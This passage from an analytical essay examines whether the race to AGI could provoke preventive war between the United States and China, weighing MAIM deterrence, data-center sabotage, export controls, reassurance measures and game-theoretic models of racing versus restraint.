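| Expected cost of attacking | 30 | 15 |

The state with AGI attacks because its attack is more effective and less risky, even though it has less at stake. It might use AGI to plan the attack and to defend itself against retaliation. It also knows from experience what AGI can do, while the other state would have to act on a guess about an unfinished system.

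The result holds only if AGI is a great help in war. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive an AGI-assisted attack, the risk of general war might be 10 percent for both states. The loss to the state with AGI would then be 30, and it would do better to leave its rival alone. The American nuclear monopoly is also evidence for restraint, since the United States expected to lose it but did not attack.

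### Closer to Copeland than to Organski

In Organski's theory, the period when one state has a monopoly on AGI should be safe, because that is when its lead over other states is widest. Burdette and Demelash see more danger in the leader's fear that its monopoly will end. Their view is close to Copeland's, that the strongest state has a reason to act quickly once it expects to decline.

An attack by the state that is behind would also fit Copeland's theory better than Organski's. Organski's challenger fights because it has grown strong enough to win, while a state that attacked to prevent a monopoly would fight because it expected to become much weaker. Copeland thinks a declining state may attack from second place when there are only two great powers.

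Organski's idea of satisfaction still matters for the fourth variable. A government that thinks its rival broadly accepts the international order will not see conflict as inevitable, so it will have less reason to attack even if it expects a large shift in power. Copeland gives satisfaction less weight because he thinks states can never be sure what their rivals will want later.

Copeland's theory also suggests a limit to Burdette and Demelash's finding. A leader with far more chips than its rival could lose its monopoly on AGI and still expect to stay ahead, so its decline would be neither deep nor inevitable. The American advantage in computing power therefore makes an American attack less likely, even though it could help the United States get the monopoly.

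### How much do beliefs matter?

Clark concludes from the RAND research that officials need to understand powerful AI to prepare for it, but that those who are convinced of its power may be more willing to attack. Keeping officials ignorant would be a poor solution, because they might panic when a rival announced a breakthrough. They could instead learn both how large the military benefits might be and how uncertain those benefits are.

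RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation, suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do could make the pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they can't measure.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides a little evidence from a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. That is worrying because someone might use those procedures to question the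 evidence for an attack. But the participants did not have to live with the results of their advice.

In a 2026 simulation of nuclear crises, Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used language models instead of people. The models playing leaders of declining states produced arguments for acting before their position got worse. This is weak evidence about real leaders, who have cities, careers and families to lose. The models' training data also almost certainly included Thucydides, histories of July 1914 and many explanations of preventive war, so their output may have repeated the theory that the simulation seemed to support.

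The simulation is better evidence of the advice that governments might get if they consult such models in a crisis. Payne has doubts about that advice too. In earlier work, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he argued that AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

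### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could help keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, they argue that a state racing for AI dominance endangers all the others, because it could gain the power to threaten their survival or lose control of its AI, which would put everyone in danger, including its own citizens.

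Hendrycks and his coauthors expect that if a state races for a lead in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert interference to physical attacks on data centers. A government that expects this has little to gain from racing. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they think the great powers are already approaching it.

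The argument concerns superintelligence, which Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines as a system that exceeds human capabilities in all strategically important domains. Delaney breaks the argument into separate claims, which helps because the threat can fail at several points. The threatened state has to notice the project in time, be willing to attack it, and do enough damage to matter. The racing state then has to stop instead of retaliating or starting again in secret. If each of these four steps had an independent 80 percent chance of success, all four would succeed about 41 percent of the time.

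The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also misleading because nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) says that under MAIM, a state responds to a rival's bid for dominance with preventive sabotage. The state has to attack first, in peacetime, because of what the rival's computers might later produce.

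*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat to attack is not credible and that making it would be destabilizing. One problem is the lack of a clear threshold for attacking. AI companies improve their models a little at a time, and the same data center can train a commercial chatbot or a system meant to dominate other countries. A government that attacks early may be attacking an ordinary product, but if it waits for proof, it may be too late.

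Poor intelligence makes this worse. Suppose one large AI project in ten is a bid for dominance, and a rival's spies flag 80 percent of those but also 20 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100 projects, they would flag 8 real bids and 18 harmless projects, so fewer than a third of the flagged projects would be real bids.

A government might attack on evidence that weak if it were frightened enough. In the earlier example of secret weapons programs, a 19 percent chance that a program existed was enough to justify a strike if the feared jump in power was large. The more a government fears superintelligence, the more likely it is to attack a project that poses no threat.

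An attacker might also face hundreds of targets. Suppose a country spreads its computing power evenly over 200 sites and loses 50 of them. If its progress depends only on computing power, work that would have taken 12 months now takes 16. The attacker would have risked war for a four-month delay, which is shorter than the average lag of seven months between the best American and Chinese models. An attack could achieve more against a country that relied on a few very large sites, but that country would have a strong reason to spread its computing power over more of them.

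The MAIM proposal contains some answers to these problems. Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to agree on a ladder of responses that starts with espionage and covert sabotage and leaves physical attacks for last. They also want countries to put data centers far from cities and to be more open about what happens inside them. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that a threshold does not have to be exact to deter, since Cold War red lines were often vague too, and that the alternatives to deterrence are worse.

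The reply about vague thresholds is only partly convincing. In the Cold War, a government unsure where the line was could be cautious by keeping its troops at home. An AI company would have to give up ordinary research to be similarly cautious, because nobody knows which experiment will matter.

The ladder is a better answer to the concern about escalation. A state would be more willing to interfere covertly with a rival's project than to bomb it, so the threat of sabotage is more believable. But the rival could mistake covert sabotage for an accident, repair the damage and carry on without learning that it had crossed a line. MAIM is therefore more believable as a way to slow a rival than to make it give up.

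### Would the United States attack Chinese data centers?

The possibility of an American attack received much more public attention in August 2026. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS. He recommends that the US government hold an exercise to work out under what circumstances, and how, it might try to block a Chinese AGI.

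Stokes divides the race between the United States and China into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. The case for an American attack arises if China makes a surprise breakthrough and comes close first. The United States would then be trying to prevent a Chinese monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider the less likely reason for an attack.

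A "laggard state" might sabotage the leading state's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, according to the paper as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also considers bombing data centers, but he calls this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

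Headlines such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) made the proposal sound more like a call for war than it was. Planning for an attack is different from recommending one. A planning exercise might persuade officials that an attack was hopeless, but it might also make an attack seem like a normal option.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers because of how China might use them in the future, and warned that it could start a war between two nuclear powers. In China, the AI researcher Peng Jiahao dismissed the talk of attacks as a sign that the United States was getting rattled (看看新闻全球眼, *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了*, 2026).

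Peng's reaction suggests a drawback to discussing such plans in public. Chinese officials who read about them have more reason to think that conflict is inevitable and to protect or hide their data centers. That would make a later attack on those data centers less effective and a Chinese attack on American ones easier to justify. Public planning could also deter China, but only if China knew what it had to avoid doing, which the United States has not yet specified.

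Data centers are already military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so the case provides little evidence about an attack on China.

The American decision in 1964 not to attack China's nuclear facilities is a closer comparison. China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with then, but it now has hundreds of warheads. An attack would look worthwhile today only if an American government feared AGI far more than President Johnson's advisers feared a Chinese bomb.

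Two of Stokes's own arguments weaken the case for a strike. He thinks AGI would not automatically bring dominance, so the United States might still have time to respond after China built it. He also warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or in ways outsiders can't observe. A president might then never have a clear moment to decide.

### Making an attack less useful

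Frelinger and Mueller would rather make the United States hard to hurt than threaten to attack. Under the strategy they call AGI Rideout, the United States would mainly make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they change. They took the idea from developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Their priority is to avoid disaster however the technology develops, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

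Burdette and Demelash also recommend resilience. If building AGI requires enormous amounts of computing power, they favor dispersed and hardened data centers with spare capacity, so that progress does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. In the earlier table, the state with AGI expected its attack to prevent 80 percent of the loss. If its rival's precautions cut that to 40 percent, the benefit of attacking would fall from 24 to 12, below the cost of 15.

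However, resilience conflicts with MAIM, because the threat of sabotage deters a state only if its AI projects are vulnerable. If both countries protected their data centers well, neither could stop the other from racing.

Many Cold War strategists thought war was less likely if nuclear weapons were safe from attack, because neither side then had to use them quickly, and if cities remained vulnerable, because each side then had something to lose. Frelinger and Mueller treat data centers more like the weapons, while Hendrycks and his coauthors treat them more like the cities. If AGI gives a modest or temporary advantage, Frelinger and Mueller have the better case, because a rival can wait without losing much. If it gives lasting dominance, a rival that sees the other side protecting its data centers may attack before the protections are in place.

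The United States could reduce this danger by protecting its data centers gradually and by reassuring China about its aims. The other half of Rideout, defending against AI-enabled weapons, also helps. A state with such defenses loses less if its rival gets AGI first, so it has less reason to attack, and it can build them without threatening anyone's data centers.

### Losing the race, war and loss of control

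Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to AGI carries three risks. The first is losing, since at most one country can win and it may not be the United States. The second is war, and the third is that people lose control of AI far more intelligent than they are.

Rendall and colleagues add several risks of war to those that Burdette and Demelash consider. AI capabilities are harder to count than planes and missiles, and the available tests are imprecise, so both sides might think they would win. Secret cyberattacks could have the same effect if one side entered a crisis without knowing that its enemy had already compromised its systems. This is Fearon's problem of hidden information, and AI could make it harder to solve because more of each side's strength would be invisible.

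Rendall and colleagues also worry that governments will let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. They think weaker states that are losing ground might want systems like the Soviet Union's "dead hand," which was built to automate part of the decision to retaliate. A state might adopt one because it feared a disarming attack, even if Fearon is right that no such attack would work. A false alarm would then be more dangerous, since people would have less time to notice the mistake.

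The risk of losing control makes the AI race different from the contests in Organski, Gilpin and Copeland, who assume that some state will end up in charge. Rendall and colleagues point out that superintelligence might end up in charge instead. A state that fears this has another reason to sabotage its rival, because a careless rival could endanger everyone. But the same fear also gives it a reason not to race, which a state competing for territory or trade does not have.

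How bad would losing control of AI have to be to outweigh the benefit of winning? Suppose control of AI is worth 100. If both countries hold back, they share it equally. If one races alone, it has a 90 percent chance of winning, and there is a 10 percent chance that people lose control of AI. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, but the risk of losing control doubles to 20 percent. Let *X* be the harm to each country if people lose control. The table gives the expected value to one country.

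| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 | 9 − 0.1*X* |
| Race | 81 − 0.1*X* | 40 − 0.2*X* |

Whatever the other does, each country does better to race if *X* is below 310 and to hold back if *X* is above 310. With these figures, a government should hold back if it thinks losing control would be a little more than three times as bad as winning would be good. Human extinction would surely be worse than that, but a government that sees loss of control as a temporary accident might still race.

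The answer also depends on how much racing adds to the risk. If a country thinks its rival will build superintelligence anyway, and that joining the race would raise the risk only from 10 percent to 12 percent, holding back makes sense only if *X* is above 1,750, more than five times the earlier threshold. Governments can therefore agree that superintelligence is dangerous but disagree about whether to race, because they have different views of their rivals.

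Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence. They want the United States to put safety first, on its own and with China, and to avoid provoking a race. CNAS partly supports this reading of China. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI developers the way it guides those in Silicon Valley. If that is right, an American sprint for AGI could persuade China to join a race it might otherwise stay out of.

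## What could the AI leader offer instead of force?

In late 2026, American policy toward Chinese AI is mainly to deny China access to technology. Export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them, with exceptions such as Nvidia's permission to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Washington has also cracked down on distillation. The two governments still talk. Reuters reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July 2026, two months before the American accusations against six Chinese companies.

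### The case for denial

Anthropic, which supports tighter controls and would benefit from them commercially, argues that chips are the best thing to deny China because it already has talent, data and cheap electricity. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. As models do more of the research, a lead in chips becomes a lead in models. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

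Anthropic also thinks denial makes AI safer. In a close race, companies have more reason to skip safety tests and governments have more reason to put off regulation. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only three of thirteen top Chinese labs had published any safety test results. But a large lead over China would remove only part of the competitive pressure, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also race each other.

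Critics often object that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programs years before the controls and has still made little progress on the hardest parts of the process. This timing shows that the controls did not create China's ambition, but they may still have strengthened it.

Under Copeland's theory of trade expectations, the effect of the controls depends on what Beijing expects next. In the earlier trade example, a country gets 110 units with trade, 100 alone and 85 after a cutoff. If those figures apply to chips and Chinese leaders think an export license has only an even chance of lasting, relying on American chips is worth 97.5 to them, less than the 100 from relying on their own. A license that any president can cancel therefore gives China access to chips but little confidence that the access will last.

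Three administrations in a row have restricted chip sales, so Chinese leaders probably expect restrictions already, and another small one would not surprise them much. Closing most of the remaining loopholes, as Anthropic recommends, would be a bigger change and would show them that China could not catch up by waiting.

### Reassure and reward

Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to discourage an attack on a country's AI industry. The country can protect its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or "reassure and reward" its rival so that peace looks better than attacking. Reassurance and rewards matter because a desperate state, like Japan in 1941, may start a disastrous war if it finds peace intolerable.

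Rewards can range from transparency about what American companies are building to joint development and technology exchange between American and Chinese firms. Mueller also mentions an international project that includes American allies but not China. Such a project might reassure Beijing if it thought the allies would restrain Washington.

Mueller thinks rewards may work better with other countries than with China, at least in the near term, because reputations change slowly and foreign audiences notice whatever confirms their suspicions. Rewards also need to be credible, so they work best when they continue over time and depend on good behavior.

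The main difficulty is that sharing technology may make a rival less hostile but also better able to attack. Suppose the rival has a 20 percent chance of attacking, and an attack would do 50 units of damage to the leader, for an expected damage of 10. If shared technology raises the damage to 70, sharing makes the leader safer only if the chance of attack falls below about 14 percent. If sharing doubles the damage, the chance has to fall by more than half.

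The rival can also keep the shared technology after relations sour. Suppose sharing cuts the chance of attack to 10 percent, so the expected loss is 7. If relations later sour and the chance returns to 20 percent, the expected loss rises to 14. Sharing is then worthwhile only if the better relations have more than a 57 percent chance of lasting. If the leader could take the technology back without angering its rival further, the expected loss would return only to 10, its level without sharing, and sharing would be worth trying however unlikely the better relations were to last. But a rival that knows the leader can do this has good reason not to rely on the technology, which makes the reward less valuable.

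Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, doubt that rivals can inspect each other's AI, so transparency, which looks like the easiest reward to offer, may be hard to provide. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's other weapons, but an inspector checking how a country uses an AI model would probably need to see its algorithms and training data, which are both military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that the leading states and companies agree to give military AI visible markers, such as distinct hardware, so that rivals could tell it from commercial AI.

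Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful about inspection in *The Manhattan Trap*. They consider only a state project to build superintelligence, which they think would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. They may be right about a dedicated project, but today the same companies build frontier models for both businesses and armed forces, so Vaynman and Volpe describe the present better.

### Promising not to dominate

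In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in everything and keep that position indefinitely. They are not sure such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared for its survival might attack to prevent it.

A promise of restraint is hard to believe for two reasons. The penalty for breaking it may look large today but seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A country's aims can also change, so a president's restraint today is weak evidence of how later leaders will act.

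Patell and Guest use a game to show why a leader can't prove its good intentions by spending money. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 from dominating its rival, and any leader would lose 30 in a preventive war. A restrained leader would pay up to 30 for a gesture that averted the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 130, because it would avoid the war and also get the chance to dominate. It would therefore match any gesture a restrained leader was willing to make, so the rival learns nothing from the gesture, whether the leader pays at once or in installments.

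A penalty of at least 100, imposed only if the leader breaks its promise, would make even an aggressive leader keep its word. Public promises create some such penalty, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the leader.

A larger penalty could come from escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States tried to dominate a rival. Patell and Guest doubt that it would be politically acceptable to put enough in escrow to deter an aggressive leader, and a country with a decisive advantage might take the chips back by force.

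The strongest assurance would make domination impossible, for example through AI models that refuse to help with it or weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. The United States would also have to prove that it had no secret systems without these limits, and that the limited systems would not help build successors that lacked them.

Patell and Guest suggest easier steps. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how models should behave, appoint officials with records of restraint, and give Congress more say over first strikes. A law on first strikes would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled strike might involve no troops and end much sooner.

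They expect each of these steps to be weak on its own, but that may be enough to keep an uncertain rival from attacking. Suppose China sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it against China. The combined risk is 12.5 percent. If China would attack only when the risk was above 10 percent, the United States would need to lower the last of these chances from 50 percent to just under 40 percent. This is the best argument for restraint measures, because China would not have to trust the United States completely.

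### When is it rational to slow down?

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. It defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first.

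Each country will accelerate whatever the other does if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, before counting the risk. If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, this gain is 12. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two values of *c*.

| | *c* = 5 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 77 | 62 |
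| Its rival accelerates alone | 53 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |

When *c* is 5, each country does better to accelerate, and both end up with 65 instead of 70. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When *c* is 20, a country does best to keep to the baseline if its rival does too, but to accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate. Katzke and Futerman similarly describe the race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma" in which states race only if they think others will.

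This model assumes that the second country to accelerate adds no further risk, so a country never gains by holding back alone. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption. In the earlier example of losing control of AI, a second country racing doubled the risk, and a country that feared losing control enough did better to hold back even if its rival raced.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and both countries profit from lesser advances until then. Suppose each earns 3 a round if both keep to the baseline and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 4. Each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. With *c* at 5 and a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 97 and breaking it is worth 86. With a 50 percent chance, keeping it is worth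 73 and breaking it is worth 74, so the agreement fails. Restraint is therefore easier to agree on while AGI seems far off, as long as each country can tell whether the other is cheating.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) at first finds even less room for cooperation. In its single-round game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. The competition gets worse when Root adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes. Repeated rounds can support cooperation, as they do for Abraham and colleagues, but don't guarantee it. Root finds that cooperation on nonproliferation could become possible once the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and loss of control.

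In neither model does a country share technology in exchange for restraint. Abraham and colleagues let countries choose only their pace, and the cooperation Root describes is meant to keep AGI from spreading. But sharing profits fits easily into the first model because it narrows the gap between *A* and *B*. With *c* at 5, the countries escape the prisoner's dilemma if that gap is less than 25. If the winner gave 18 of its 100 units to the loser, they would have 82 and 58, a gap of 24. Once it had AGI, the winner would prefer to keep the 18 units, so there would need to be a penalty for breaking the promise to share.

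### A bargain that includes sharing

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models an exchange of technology for restraint. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. In return, the laggard stops its own research and gives up its chance to build transformative AI first. The laggard gets tested technology for free, and both countries avoid the accidents its research might have caused. If either breaks the deal, the race resumes.

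The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power as long as they don't build nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build such weapons but only nine have.

Whether the deal works depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to win. If it is far behind, the leader may see no threat and keep its discoveries to itself. In one example, where winning matters a great deal and ordinary AI advances are also valuable, a deal is possible only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The leader will share with a laggard that is further behind if it fears the laggard's accidents enough.

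This complicates Anthropic's view that the United States can best engage China on safety from a position of great strength. A larger lead may make China more willing to accept a deal, but it also gives the United States less reason to offer one or keep it.

Stafford and Trager also explain why paying the laggard to stop may fail. The laggard could take a single payment and then keep racing. If the leader pays in stages, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and the laggard can foresee this. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal.

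This argument is persuasive for a race whose loser can tolerate losing. The model does not include war, and the loser suffers only a fixed loss. Many countries that gave up nuclear weapons had an ally's nuclear forces to protect them, while China would be relying on the United States itself to show restraint. China would probably not stop its own research unless it also believed some of the assurances that Patell and Guest describe.

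### What would each offer give away?

The effect of an offer depends on how long China would need to get the same thing on its own and on whether the United States could take back what it gave. The estimates below are rough judgments based on the gaps between the two countries in 2026. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.

| What the leader shares | Likely shift in power | Can it take this back? |
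|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Small, although more reliable models are also more useful to armed forces | No |
| Model access over the internet | Small to moderate, since customers can copy some abilities through distillation | Mostly |
| Weights of a year-old model | Small if Chinese models are only months behind | No |
| Weights of the best model | Large at first, but China might have caught up within a year anyway | No |
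| Rented computing power | Moderate to large, depending on the amount | Yes, but not the models that customers have trained with it |
| Exported chips | Large, because China's own chips are years behind | No, although they become outdated |
| Profits | Depends on the amount and how China spends it | Only future payments |

China is much further behind in chips than in models, so exporting current chips could give away more of the American lead than releasing the best model would. Washington's main exception to its policy of denying China AI technology has been for chips, though the chip it allowed, the H200, is not Nvidia's newest.

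This comparison would change if AI began to speed up its own development. The best model's weights might then be worth years of ordinary research, and even a year-old model could be far better than anything China had. China would also gain more from chips and weights together than from either alone, because it needs chips to run many copies of a model.

Safety methods are the easiest thing to share because the leader benefits when its rival uses them. An accident in a Chinese lab could harm Americans too. Stimson's offer to share atomic science in 1945 had no such benefit for the United States, since a safer Soviet bomb program would still have produced a bomb. The same problem could arise with AI if better safety methods let China deploy powerful military systems that it would otherwise consider too unreliable.

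### Which offers fit the theories?

Organski, Gilpin and Copeland did not rank offers like these, so the following is an inference from their theories.

Organski's theory supports sharing profits and model access, because he thought challengers were dissatisfied with their share of the benefits. Modest payments should also do little to speed China's rise, since he thought a country's power came mainly from within. Large chip exports fit the theory less well, because they could help China catch up before anyone knew whether it was satisfied. A leader following the theory would share more readily with a rival that already accepted most of the international order.

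Because Gilpin expected a leader's technology to spread, his theory favors trading away what China will soon have anyway, such as older model weights, while China would still give something in return. The United States would do best to use what it gains to support the next round of innovation.

Copeland's theory implies that the United States should offer China steady access rather than generous access. Long-term licenses for chips a few years behind the best, along with dependable access to models, would give China reason to expect trade to continue. The United States would still hold back the most advanced chipmaking machines, which could end China's dependence and make American decline much harder to reverse. It can take the risk of this policy while it has far more computing power than China. If it lost that advantage, Copeland would expect it to take a harder line, and the chips it had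 already sold would make its position worse.
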